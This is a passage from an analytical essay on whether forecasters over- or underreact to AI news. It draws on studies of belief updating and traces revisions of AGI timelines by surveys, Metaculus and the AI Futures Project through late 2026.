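Together, the results make a good case against automatically lowering forecasts of benchmark scores. The case is weaker for forecasts of how AI will affect everyday work, because there are few results to check.

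### Whether coverage caused any of the errors

Much of the evidence that people underestimated AI comes from before the heaviest coverage. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the Metaculus questions closed before the release or soon after it, so the participants were not discounting heavy news coverage of chatbots. The AI Digest respondents made their forecasts during the boom, and their median benchmark forecasts were mostly close to the actual results. Coverage may have helped people catch up with the technology, but the earlier and later groups were too different for the comparison to show this.

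These surveys also don't compare errors on heavily covered developments with errors on obscure ones, which is the comparison that matters most for attention bias. They show only whether forecasts were too high or too low on average. Suppose forecasters predict scores on ten famous benchmarks and ten obscure ones, and their predictions are 5 points too high on each famous benchmark and 15 points too low on each obscure one. On average they are 5 points too low, so they seem to have underestimated AI, even though they overestimated it on every famous benchmark.

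A study could separate the two effects by choosing a few hundred AI developments before anyone knows how they will turn out. Researchers would record how much coverage each received, collect forecasts, and wait for the results. They would then estimate

forecast error = a + b × coverage

Here the forecast error is the forecast minus the result, adjusted so that different kinds of question are comparable. If a is negative, people expect too little from developments with no coverage. If b is positive, forecasts become more optimistic, relative to the results, as coverage rises. Researchers would need to analyse good and bad news separately, because heavy coverage of a disappointing model could push forecasts too low.

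Even then, the most covered developments might be harder to predict. An experiment would control for this better. Researchers could show every forecaster the same new benchmark result, half of them as a plain line in a table and the other half as a front-page story with no extra information. If the second group changed their forecasts more and were less accurate, prominence would be the likely cause.

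The evidence so far is only suggestive. Prieto found no relation between the accuracy of a Metaculus forecast and the number of people who forecast on the question. That number is a rough sign of interest, but it ranged only from about 25 to 100 and may have had little to do with news coverage.

*Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) provides more direct evidence. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, found that all his errors had overestimated progress. His forecasts based on measured trends, such as scores on Atari games, did well, while those based on experts' enthusiasm or on how fashionable a field seemed did worse. He had given a 70% chance to an impressive advance in transfer learning (using what a model has learned on one task to help it with another), and later thought he had relied too much on the excitement around the subject. He made only about a dozen forecasts, and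 several had no upper limit, so those could not have been too low.

In a larger example, the o3 announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% within two months of the benchmark's release. People who answered the AI Digest survey before the announcement gave a median forecast about 30% below the eventual result, while those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The later group seem to have overreacted slightly to the news, but they were still much closer than the earlier group.

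## How people can overreact to a headline and still miss the trend

A few eager buyers can push up a share price, especially when it is hard to bet that it will fall. An average of many people's forecasts is harder to move. Suppose 100 people each give an AI milestone a 40% chance, and five of them read an exciting article and jump to 90%. The average rises only to 42.5%, and the median stays at 40%. Evidence that attention distorts share prices is therefore weak evidence that it distorts the forecasts of a large group.

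Averaging helps only if people make different mistakes that cancel out, though. If all 100 forecasters read the same article and each raises her forecast by ten points too much, the average will also rise by ten points too much.

### Availability

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1973 that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called availability. In one of their experiments, people listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of them famous people of one sex and 20 of them less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly thought the recording had more names of the sex with the famous people. Other listeners, who had to write down the names they remembered, recalled about 12 of the 19 famous names and 8 of the 20 others.

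Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind often works, because people come across common things more often and remember them more easily. It fails when the examples are memorable for another reason, such as fame. A manager who wonders how often AI agents finish office tasks may think of one spectacular demonstration or one notorious blunder and overlook hundreds of ordinary attempts that nobody wrote about.

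The listeners had to rely on memory, but a forecaster who can look up a success rate needs the shortcut less. The experiment therefore applies more to casual opinions about AI than to careful forecasts. It also gives no way to calculate how far a piece of news will move someone's forecast.

### Diagnostic expectations

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer turned a related idea into a formula. When news makes an outcome more likely, the outcome also comes to mind more easily, and people give it more weight than even the new evidence justifies. Their theory, called diagnostic expectations, is

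forecast = R₁ + θ(R₁ − R₀)

Here R₁ is the rational forecast after the news, R₀ is the rational forecast before it, and θ is the strength of the overreaction. If θ is zero, the forecast is rational.

Suppose the evidence supports a forecast that the best AI model will score 40% on a benchmark at the end of the year. Then a strong new model comes out, and the evidence supports 50%. With θ at 0.5, people will forecast 50 + 0.5 × (50 − 40) = 55%. If the next month brings no news, the rational forecast stays at 50%, the latest revision is zero, and people's forecasts drop back to 50%. Enthusiasm would appear to rise and fade, although nothing disappointing had happened.

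In this theory people's forecasts always move in the right direction, a property that Bordalo and colleagues call the "kernel of truth". The theory therefore works well for exaggerated reactions to real news, such as the release of a much better model. It works less well for stale news, which doesn't change the rational forecast. It predicts that investors who already knew about EntreMed's cancer research would not react to the front-page article, so it can explain the jump in the company's shares only if many buyers were hearing about the research for the first time.

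### Testing forecasts by their revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, use an equation to test whether changes in a forecast predict its later errors:

outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast)

A positive b means that people are underreacting, and a negative b means that they are overreacting.

The average forecast can underreact simply because some forecasters haven't updated yet. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and new evidence then supports 3%. If only half of the forecasters have updated, the average rises by half a point to 2.5%. It is still half a point below 3%, so b is 1.

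Using American professional forecasts of inflation from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at 1.23, which implies that the average forecast gave new information only about 45% of the weight it deserved. The standard error is 0.50, so the true share could plausibly be from about 30% to 80%. Correcting for the delay may not have helped much in practice. In research they cite, this kind of correction cut the average squared error of consensus forecasts by only about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

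Professional forecasters might update slowly on purpose, since clients may lose confidence in someone whose forecast changes every quarter. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar delays among consumers and in inflation expectations inferred from financial markets, where this motive should matter much less.

The delay largely disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which no forecaster could have missed, and it also shrank after a few quarters of recession. Heavy attention seems to help a group catch up with important news, which supports the view that attention often makes beliefs more accurate.

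### Why individuals and averages can err in opposite directions

Bordalo and colleagues applied the revision test to both individual forecasts and the consensus, or average, forecast. They used 22 sets of American forecasts of variables such as growth, unemployment and interest rates, drawn from two surveys with around 40 forecasters each. Individuals mostly overreacted to news, while the consensus mostly underreacted. Their average estimate of θ was about 0.5, which means that individuals responded to news 50% more strongly than they should have.

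Both results can be true if each forecaster has different information. Suppose a benchmark score will turn out to be 10 points higher than everyone expects. Each forecaster has tried the new model on a few problems and has a rough estimate of the surprise. These estimates average 10 points but vary widely, and each is so unreliable that a forecaster should change her forecast by only 20% of her estimate. With θ at 0.5, she changes it by 30% instead.

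A forecaster whose clue suggests a 20-point surprise overreacts by raising her forecast 6 points when only 4 are justified. But the average forecast rises by only 3 points, 7 short of the truth, even though someone who could see all the clues would know that the surprise was close to 10 points. Each forecaster puts too much weight on her own clue and none on anyone else's. If this happened many times, the revision test would give a slope of about −0.33 for individuals and +2.33 for the consensus.

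This explanation depends on people having different information. If all forecasters rely on the same front-page story, their overreactions no longer offset what they are missing, and the consensus can overreact too. Private experiments with a new model are closer to the case where people have different information, while a product launch that everyone watches is closer to the case where they share a story.

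The individual results may have other explanations. A typing mistake looks like overreaction, because a forecaster who enters 8% instead of 3% appears to have raised her forecast sharply and will probably be too high. Bordalo and colleagues checked for measurement error and kept their conclusion. Forecasters may also exaggerate on purpose if only the most accurate one wins a prize, since they need to stand out.

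The pattern has exceptions. Individuals underreacted to news about short-term interest rates. In earlier research, stock analysts' consensus forecasts of companies' long-term profit growth overreacted, and the shares of companies whose forecasts had risen went on to do badly. The second exception matters for AI companies because much of their value depends on profits many years away.

Similarly, *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) summarizes surveys of economic and financial forecasts as showing that people overreact more at long horizons and underreact more at short ones. If AI forecasts follow the same pattern, people will be too slow to raise their forecasts of next year's benchmark scores and too quick to revise their forecasts for the 2040s.

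### Weak evidence and strong evidence

The strength of the evidence also affects which mistake people make. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested this with 500 people recruited online. A computer chose one of two decks of cards with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had more spades by the same margin. Participants knew how many cards of each suit were in each deck, saw one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a $100 bonus instead of a $10 one, though only five people received a bonus.

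The researchers varied the strength of the evidence by changing the decks. If 51% of one deck and 49% of the other are diamonds, seeing a diamond should barely change anyone's mind. If the figures are 95% and 5%, it should make her almost certain. Augenblick and his co-authors measured this strength, S, by the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the card is from one deck than from the other. They found that people responded as if the strength were

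perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

The table shows what this curve implies for four pairs of decks.

| Diamonds in the deck with more of them | Correct answer after seeing a diamond | Answer implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 51.9% |
| 55% | 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% | about 64% |
| 95% | 95% | 88% |

People treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it really was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong as it really was. Most earlier experiments had tested only fairly strong evidence, which helps explain why psychologists had concluded that people usually underreact.

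Augenblick and colleagues think people usually know which way to revise their beliefs but are unsure how far. People therefore lean towards a medium-sized change, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. The theory fits the finding that people with less experience of the task, and those who felt less certain of their answers, made larger errors.

Card decks differ greatly from real news, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at different points in a game. A basket early in the game is much weaker evidence of who will win than one that takes the lead near the end. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to those in the fourth.

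The pattern may also explain why share prices tend to react too little to quarterly profits, which are strong evidence about a company's near future, and too much to a run of good quarters, which is weaker evidence about its distant future. An investor in AI companies could make both mistakes with the same revenue figures.

The theory assumes that people notice the evidence and know which way it points. If they don't know whether a new regulation will speed up AI or slow it down, Augenblick and colleagues expect them to underreact. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* argues that the pattern can also fail to hold when people neglect several features of the evidence at once. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model that predicts overreaction when the situation is complex and the evidence is noisy, as is the case with a lot of AI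 news.

People may also judge news by the most extreme past examples of its kind. In research that Augenblick and colleagues cite, investors overreacted more to types of news that had occasionally produced very large effects. Most new AI products change little, but anyone who remembers ChatGPT may treat each launch as if it could matter as much.

### How both sides could be right

People could overreact to each AI headline and still underestimate AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance. She reads a careful study of the trend in AI performance, and its results are 20 times as likely if the milestone is coming as if it is not. She then reads ten headlines, each only 10% more likely in one case than in the other. The table applies the curve from the card experiment to each piece of evidence.

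| What she reads | Correct forecast | Her forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The study alone | 95% | 88% |
| The study and ten gloomy headlines | 89% | 63% |
| The study and ten upbeat headlines | 98% | 97% |

Her forecast is too low in every row because she gave the study too little weight. It also depends too much on the headlines, which could leave it anywhere from 63% to 97%, although the correct forecasts differ by less than ten points. Anyone who saw these swings would reasonably call her gullible, but ignoring exciting news would only partly fix them and would not make her give the study more weight, which is the larger problem.

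The same process can make people too optimistic. If the study had found strong evidence against the milestone, her forecast would have been too high in every row. This could describe people who reacted strongly to each new demonstration of a driverless car but underestimated how hard the cars were to build. The theory therefore doesn't favour optimists or pessimists about AI, because who is right depends on which way the strong evidence points.

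If the forecaster had read the same trend evidence as 30 small reports instead of one study, her estimate would have reached about 99% under the curve, which is too high. People who follow AI through many minor benchmark results could therefore overreact to the trend itself. They would miss it only if they did not notice the reports, or if they saw the evidence in one large piece and discounted it. The card experiment tested single pieces of evidence, so these longer calculations are only illustrations.

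### When people change their minds too often

A forecaster's revisions can look excessive long before anyone knows the outcome. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, provide a way to check. Someone who changes her mind for good reasons is learning, so on average she should become more certain as she does it. For a probability p, they define

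movement = the sum of (new p − old p)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

If a person uses evidence correctly, her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

Suppose someone is about to toss two fair coins. The chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands heads, the chance rises to 50%. If the second then lands tails, it falls to zero. The movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125, well above 0.1875, even though every forecast was correct. The equality holds only on average over everything that could have happened:

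| Coins | Chance of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | 0.1875 |

One series of forecasts therefore proves very little. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can rule out correct updating with 95% confidence only if her movement exceeds about 2.07, which would take 23 swings of 30 points each. They suspect that the true threshold is nearer 1.31, which would still take 15 such swings. A public figure who changes his mind about AI three times in a year may be overreacting, but we can't tell from the number of changes alone.

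The test is much more powerful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 forecasts of world events that 3,408 people made between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their growing certainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of the year also tended to overreact in the second half, which suggests a lasting habit. The organizers paid people for taking part but not for being accurate, so forecasters with more at stake might do better.

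The test detects too much movement but does not identify its cause. People may overreact to news, or they may forget what they knew before it arrived. Random slips could also add movement, although Augenblick and Rabin calculate that they would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole excess.

In one comparison, prices overreacted less than people did. On Betfair, a British betting exchange, the odds during sports matches moved only about 5% too much, and about 1% too much once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very small bets. Studies of small companies' shares might suggest the opposite. Bettors can easily back either side of a match and find out within hours who was right, so they can correct errors with little difficulty.

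However, an average close to zero can hide large errors. When Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler examined about 260,000 sporting events, they found too much movement early on and too little near the end. They found a similar pattern in about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Months before an option expired, traders' implied forecasts moved back and forth although traders were learning very little. In the last two weeks, the forecasts moved about as much as they should have or too little. The bias therefore appears even in large markets with professional traders.

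### News that households remember

The best evidence linking the news people remember to their forecast errors concerns inflation. *Attention Allocation and Belief Distortions* (Ma, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Board, used 40,362 pairs of interviews from a University of Michigan survey between 1990 and 2025. The survey interviews many American households twice, six months apart. Interviewers asked people how much they expected prices to rise over the next year and what business news they had heard, recording up to two news items. Ma compared each household's inflation forecast with a machine-learning forecast based on the data available at the time.

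When a household mentioned bad news in the second interview but not in the first, the gap between its forecast and the machine's grew by 0.278 percentage points, after allowing for other differences. When a household began mentioning good news, the gap shrank by 0.301 points. Each change was roughly a tenth of the typical gap of about three points. The gap didn't clearly shrink when people stopped mentioning bad news, perhaps because the news still affected them.

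When people newly mentioned bad news about crime, trade unions or other social issues, the gap rose by 0.622 points, compared with 0.255 points for bad news about inflation. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the topics with confidence, but they suggest that a general feeling that things are going badly affects people's forecasts even when the news has little bearing on them. A frightening story about chatbots and teenagers might similarly affect someone's forecast of AI revenue.

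Good news made these forecasts more accurate mainly because most households had expected too much inflation. If they had expected too little, the same news would probably have made their forecasts less accurate, so the result is no reason to trust good news more than bad news.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a family facing higher grocery bills may both expect more inflation and remember more bad news. Ma still found much the same results after allowing for changes in households' general confidence. Ma also argues that the tone of the news affects forecasts only when people take it in, because changes in newspapers' tone had no statistically significant effect on households whose mix of good and bad news stayed the same.

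That last argument is weak. The estimated effect on those households was larger than in the full sample, 0.78 against 0.46, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. After sharp rises in newspapers' coverage of uncertainty about national security, the average gap grew by 0.646 points, while the share of households newly mentioning bad news about war rose by only 3.3 percentage points. If those extra households accounted for the whole change, their gaps would have had to grow by about 20 points on average. Other households must have reacted too, or something else changed at the same time. The study is good evidence that memorable news and forecast errors occur together, but much weaker evidence that attention causes the errors.

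### How much of this applies to AI forecasts

These experiments and tests involved names, cards, sports, world events, company profits and the economy, but not forecasts of AI. People probably make similar mistakes about AI, because the tasks have a lot in common, but those mistakes could be much larger or smaller. For example, the figure of 0.5 for θ comes from professional forecasters predicting quantities with decades of past data, which AGI doesn't have.

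The evidence from AI is only suggestive. Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores, which fits the idea that groups react too slowly to strong evidence, while FrontierMath forecasts made after OpenAI announced o3 were slightly too high, which fits the idea that people overreact to a striking event. But different people answered before and after that announcement, and the revision test requires earlier and later forecasts of the same quantity from the same people. It also requires many outcomes that don't all depend on the same few advances.

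The movement test is more promising for AGI, because researchers can use it before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. They would need to ask many people repeatedly for the probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed date, such as 2035, using the same definition of AGI each time. A series of median dates isn't enough. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of changing averages could come from someone who uses evidence correctly, if she is uncertain enough about the possible outcomes, and medians present the same difficulty. A forecaster whose expected date for AGI moves from 2045 to 2032 and back to 2040 may be overreacting to headlines, or she may have had good reasons for both changes.

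## Do forecast dates for AGI follow the news or the trend?

In January 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has worked at OpenAI, gave 2027 as his median date for AGI, meaning he thought it as likely as not to arrive by then. A year later he gave December 2030, and in April 2026 he moved back to about the middle of 2029. AI models kept improving throughout, and many other forecasters changed their dates in the same directions at about the same times. Nobody can score these dates for accuracy yet. But if forecasters were following the trend, their dates should have moved when measured progress sped up or slowed down, not just when news coverage changed.

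### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking each time when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out before the 2023 survey, in which the date was 2047 (Grace, Stewart et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

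Researchers' 2022 forecasts were so out of date that a large correction after ChatGPT's release was not necessarily an overreaction. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander points out that they expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten leading players in 2019. By his account, ChatGPT reached five of the survey's milestones about three months after the survey closed, when researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. The attention ChatGPT received may simply have made them notice what AI could already do.

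The forecasts for particular tasks moved much less than the headline date. The 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. This contrast may reflect a change of mood, with researchers feeling that AI was speeding up but unable to say where, but it is weaker when the changes are measured as a share of the time remaining. If researchers expected a task in 2028 when surveyed in 2022, and in 2027 when surveyed in 2023, the expected wait fell by a third, from six years to four. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence also fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24.

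The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than anything that happened in 2023. AI Impacts asked half of the researchers when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and the other half how likely it was to exist by certain years. The first group's answers put it 17 years away, and the second group's 34. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. People whose answers depend this much on wording probably don't have a settled date in mind, so a change of mood could easily shift their answers. But even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the previous year's combined forecast, so the wording does not explain the whole change.

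Each of these surveys also had mostly different respondents. Of about 740 researchers who answered in 2022, only 45 had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the full sample in a separate 2019 survey gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to the 2016 result. But the researchers who had answered both the 2016 and 2019 surveys moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076. That group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but it shows that a stable average can hide people changing their minds.

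More news coverage did not always lead to earlier forecasts. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2050. A December 2024 survey put the date at about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The two surveys may have combined their answers differently, but both dates were more than 20 years too late.

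### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus has two popular questions about general AI. The easier one requires a system that can pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one, Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to do well on expert questions from every field, pass a programmer's job interview and build a Lego model. Both also require the system to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation. A system might meet either standard without being able to do every human job.

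The date for the easier question began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alexander writes that forecasters then moved it 15 years later for almost no reason. In April 2022 the date fell sharply again. Most commenters on the question attributed this drop to Google's paper on PaLM, a larger language model whose results confirmed that more computing power still improved performance. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected the date, although they received far more public attention.

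The Metaculus forecasters responded more to a technical paper than to the much more famous launch of ChatGPT, which is good evidence that they were not just following the news. But the fall and rise in their forecast dates after GPT-3 looks like an overreaction that took about a year to wear off.

Kokotajlo offered another explanation for sudden jumps. He wrote that people often change their forecasts because they have thought about the arguments more carefully, but that they tend to do this thinking around the time of "splashy events", which prompt them to return to the question and discuss it. In that case, the timing of a revision would depend on attention, while its size would depend on the accumulated evidence. The date of a revision may therefore be a poor guide to what convinced the forecaster.

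The forecast date for the harder question moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026, when Wiblin recorded *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026). By 15 March 2026 it was earlier again, at September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the page. These changes are small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In late October 2025, the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045, a span of nearly 17 years.

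### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, colleagues at the AI Futures Project, have published the most detailed public record of how their forecast dates have changed. In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By AGI, Kokotajlo and Lifland mean AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. The table shows their median dates, from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and its next update.

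| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Most of the reasons forecasters give for changing their dates concern evidence. Lifland moved his date from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022, before ChatGPT, because he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. In July 2025 he moved it later after correcting errors in the group's forecasting model. But he says he doesn't remember exactly why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, and thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. This is direct evidence of social influence, though it covers only one revision by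 an unusually candid forecaster.

The move in early 2026 came from both measurement and judgment. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, because of new data from METR. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. He cut it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The first change follows the trend, but the second might reflect either real knowledge of what the model could do or the excitement of using it, and he probably could not tell which himself.

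News reports made the earlier revisions look larger than they were. The AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian* and other outlets had compared 2027, the year its forecasters once considered most likely, with new dates of a different kind, such as medians. A median is often later than the most likely year, because AGI could arrive decades from now but cannot arrive in the past. Readers who saw only the headlines would have wrongly thought that Kokotajlo had once been confident of 2027.

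Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their AGI dates in streaks. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. Kokotajlo moved his earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, then later four times between February 2025 and January 2026. If they had overreacted to each headline, they should often have partly reversed one revision at the next. Streaks are more typical of people who respond too slowly and need several revisions to catch up. But a shared mood that builds over many months could also produce streaks, so they are stronger evidence against overreaction to single headlines than against hype in general.

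Other well-known forecasters show a similar pattern. Among those who had published at least two dated forecasts using roughly similar definitions of AGI, most shifted to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, and most who revised in 2025 shifted to later ones. In one collection of such forecasts, everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. These people read each other's work and saw the same new models, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. The collection also counts quite different milestones as AGI.

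### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

GPT-5 is a useful test because its reception did not match its measured performance. Wiblin describes a story, popular among journalists and academics, that the model showed AI progress had more or less stopped. But on the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 was in the middle of the faster trend that began in 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found that start-of-year forecasts of AI research benchmarks were about right. Anyone who moved their AGI forecast later because they thought GPT-5 had fallen below the trend was mistaken about its performance.

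Yet a result that is exactly on trend can be a good reason to move a forecast later. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that new training methods will cause a burst of progress. She expects AGI in 2029 if they do and in 2035 if they don't, so her average date is the middle of 2032. After seeing an on-trend model, she lowers the chance of a burst to 15%. Her average date moves to early 2034, even though progress has not slowed.

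This is close to what ryan_greenblatt reported after GPT-5 came out. He had thought AI might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. Evidence against a sudden jump should affect the near dates most, so these changes fit his stated reasons well. He may still have ended up too cautious. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which would have taken them from GPT-5's level to about 15 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours that month, although on a new set of tasks.

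Many forecasters had other technical reasons for pessimism in 2025. Wiblin says that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had become much better at mathematics and code but not at jobs like booking a flight. More than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and the world did not have enough chips to keep extending that time. By July 2026 Wiblin had partly withdrawn this second argument. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that using AI to complete METR's tasks still cost about 3% as much as paying a person, even as the tasks grew longer.

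The episode makes it harder to separate mood from evidence. If many people accept the same plausible argument and it turns out to be wrong, their dates will move together and then move back. This looks just like spreading pessimism, but the remedy is to check the argument rather than read fewer headlines.

Opinion turned again after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Programmers found that it could do substantial projects on its own, and Wiblin says that tens of thousands of them were excited about it in December. But the trend did not change in either of the main measures of progress. Time horizons kept doubling about every four months. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2025, and a year later the AI Futures Project put the current level at 161. On those figures, the index rose by 11 points in the year when opinion swung from gloom to excitement,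 less than the 15 points a year that the group considered normal.

So the change of opinion did not follow the indexes. It may have followed something they do not capture well, which is the point at which a tool becomes worth using. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes, and giving it to an AI agent takes 20 minutes of instructions and checking. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the whole job herself. Delegating saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than a third of the time:

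20 + (1 − p) × 60 < 60, so p > 1/3

An agent that improves from 30% to 40% has made ordinary progress, but it now saves the programmer time instead of wasting it. The change is more abrupt on long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake about 13% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will do so about 61% of the time.

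Customers' spending supports this explanation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. According to Wiblin, the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and the middle of 2026, although the cost of computing power had been falling by about 30% a year. Fashion is unlikely to explain most of this demand, although companies might pay for a fashionable tool for a few months without benefiting from it.

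But most of this evidence came out after opinion had changed. Programmers who tried Opus 4.5 in December had good evidence of their own, but people who only read their posts were seeing the same evidence repeated many times. It was also evidence about programming, while AGI requires AI to do well at much messier work. Wiblin took this into account. He listed the growth of time horizons as something he had expected, counted AI's poor record at running businesses as a reason for a later date, and moved his date earlier by only about a year.

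### People who answered twice

People with strong or changing opinions are more likely to publish them, so well-known forecasters may change their forecasts more than experts in general do. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem by asking the same people again, whether or not they have anything new to say. Its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked how important AI will be by 2040, repeating a question from the summer of 2025, before opinion turned. Panellists answered on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 one of the century, like electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, like agriculture.

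*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. These changes are far smaller than the reversal that Karpathy and other programmers described. But one level on this scale separates electricity from agriculture, so a panellist could change her mind a good deal and still stay within one level of her first answer.

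The panel also gave dates for AGI, but only once, so the dates cannot show whether its forecasts changed. The definition was a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

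When the survey opened, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. Experts predicted that the longest horizon at that success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' forecast implied that horizons would double about every seven months, the pace before the middle of 2024. At the four-month pace since then, the horizon would pass six hours by the end of the year. Todd, who is also on the panel, predicted six hours. He says his earlier forecasts were often too low because he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he put them about halfway between the old pace and the new one. Many panellists may have done the same. The typical expert was still giving the trend too little weight, even after months of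 excitement about AI agents.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The latest revisions followed a single document. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

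They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group had not applied that assumption consistently before August, so the forecasts are not strictly comparable with the dates in the table.

A large revision made sense if METR was right. Under the AI Futures Project's own model, so much acceleration by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. Measured progress also changed this time, with the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rising from 161 in August to 174 by November. In this respect, the November revisions followed the trend much more closely than the previous year's swings did.

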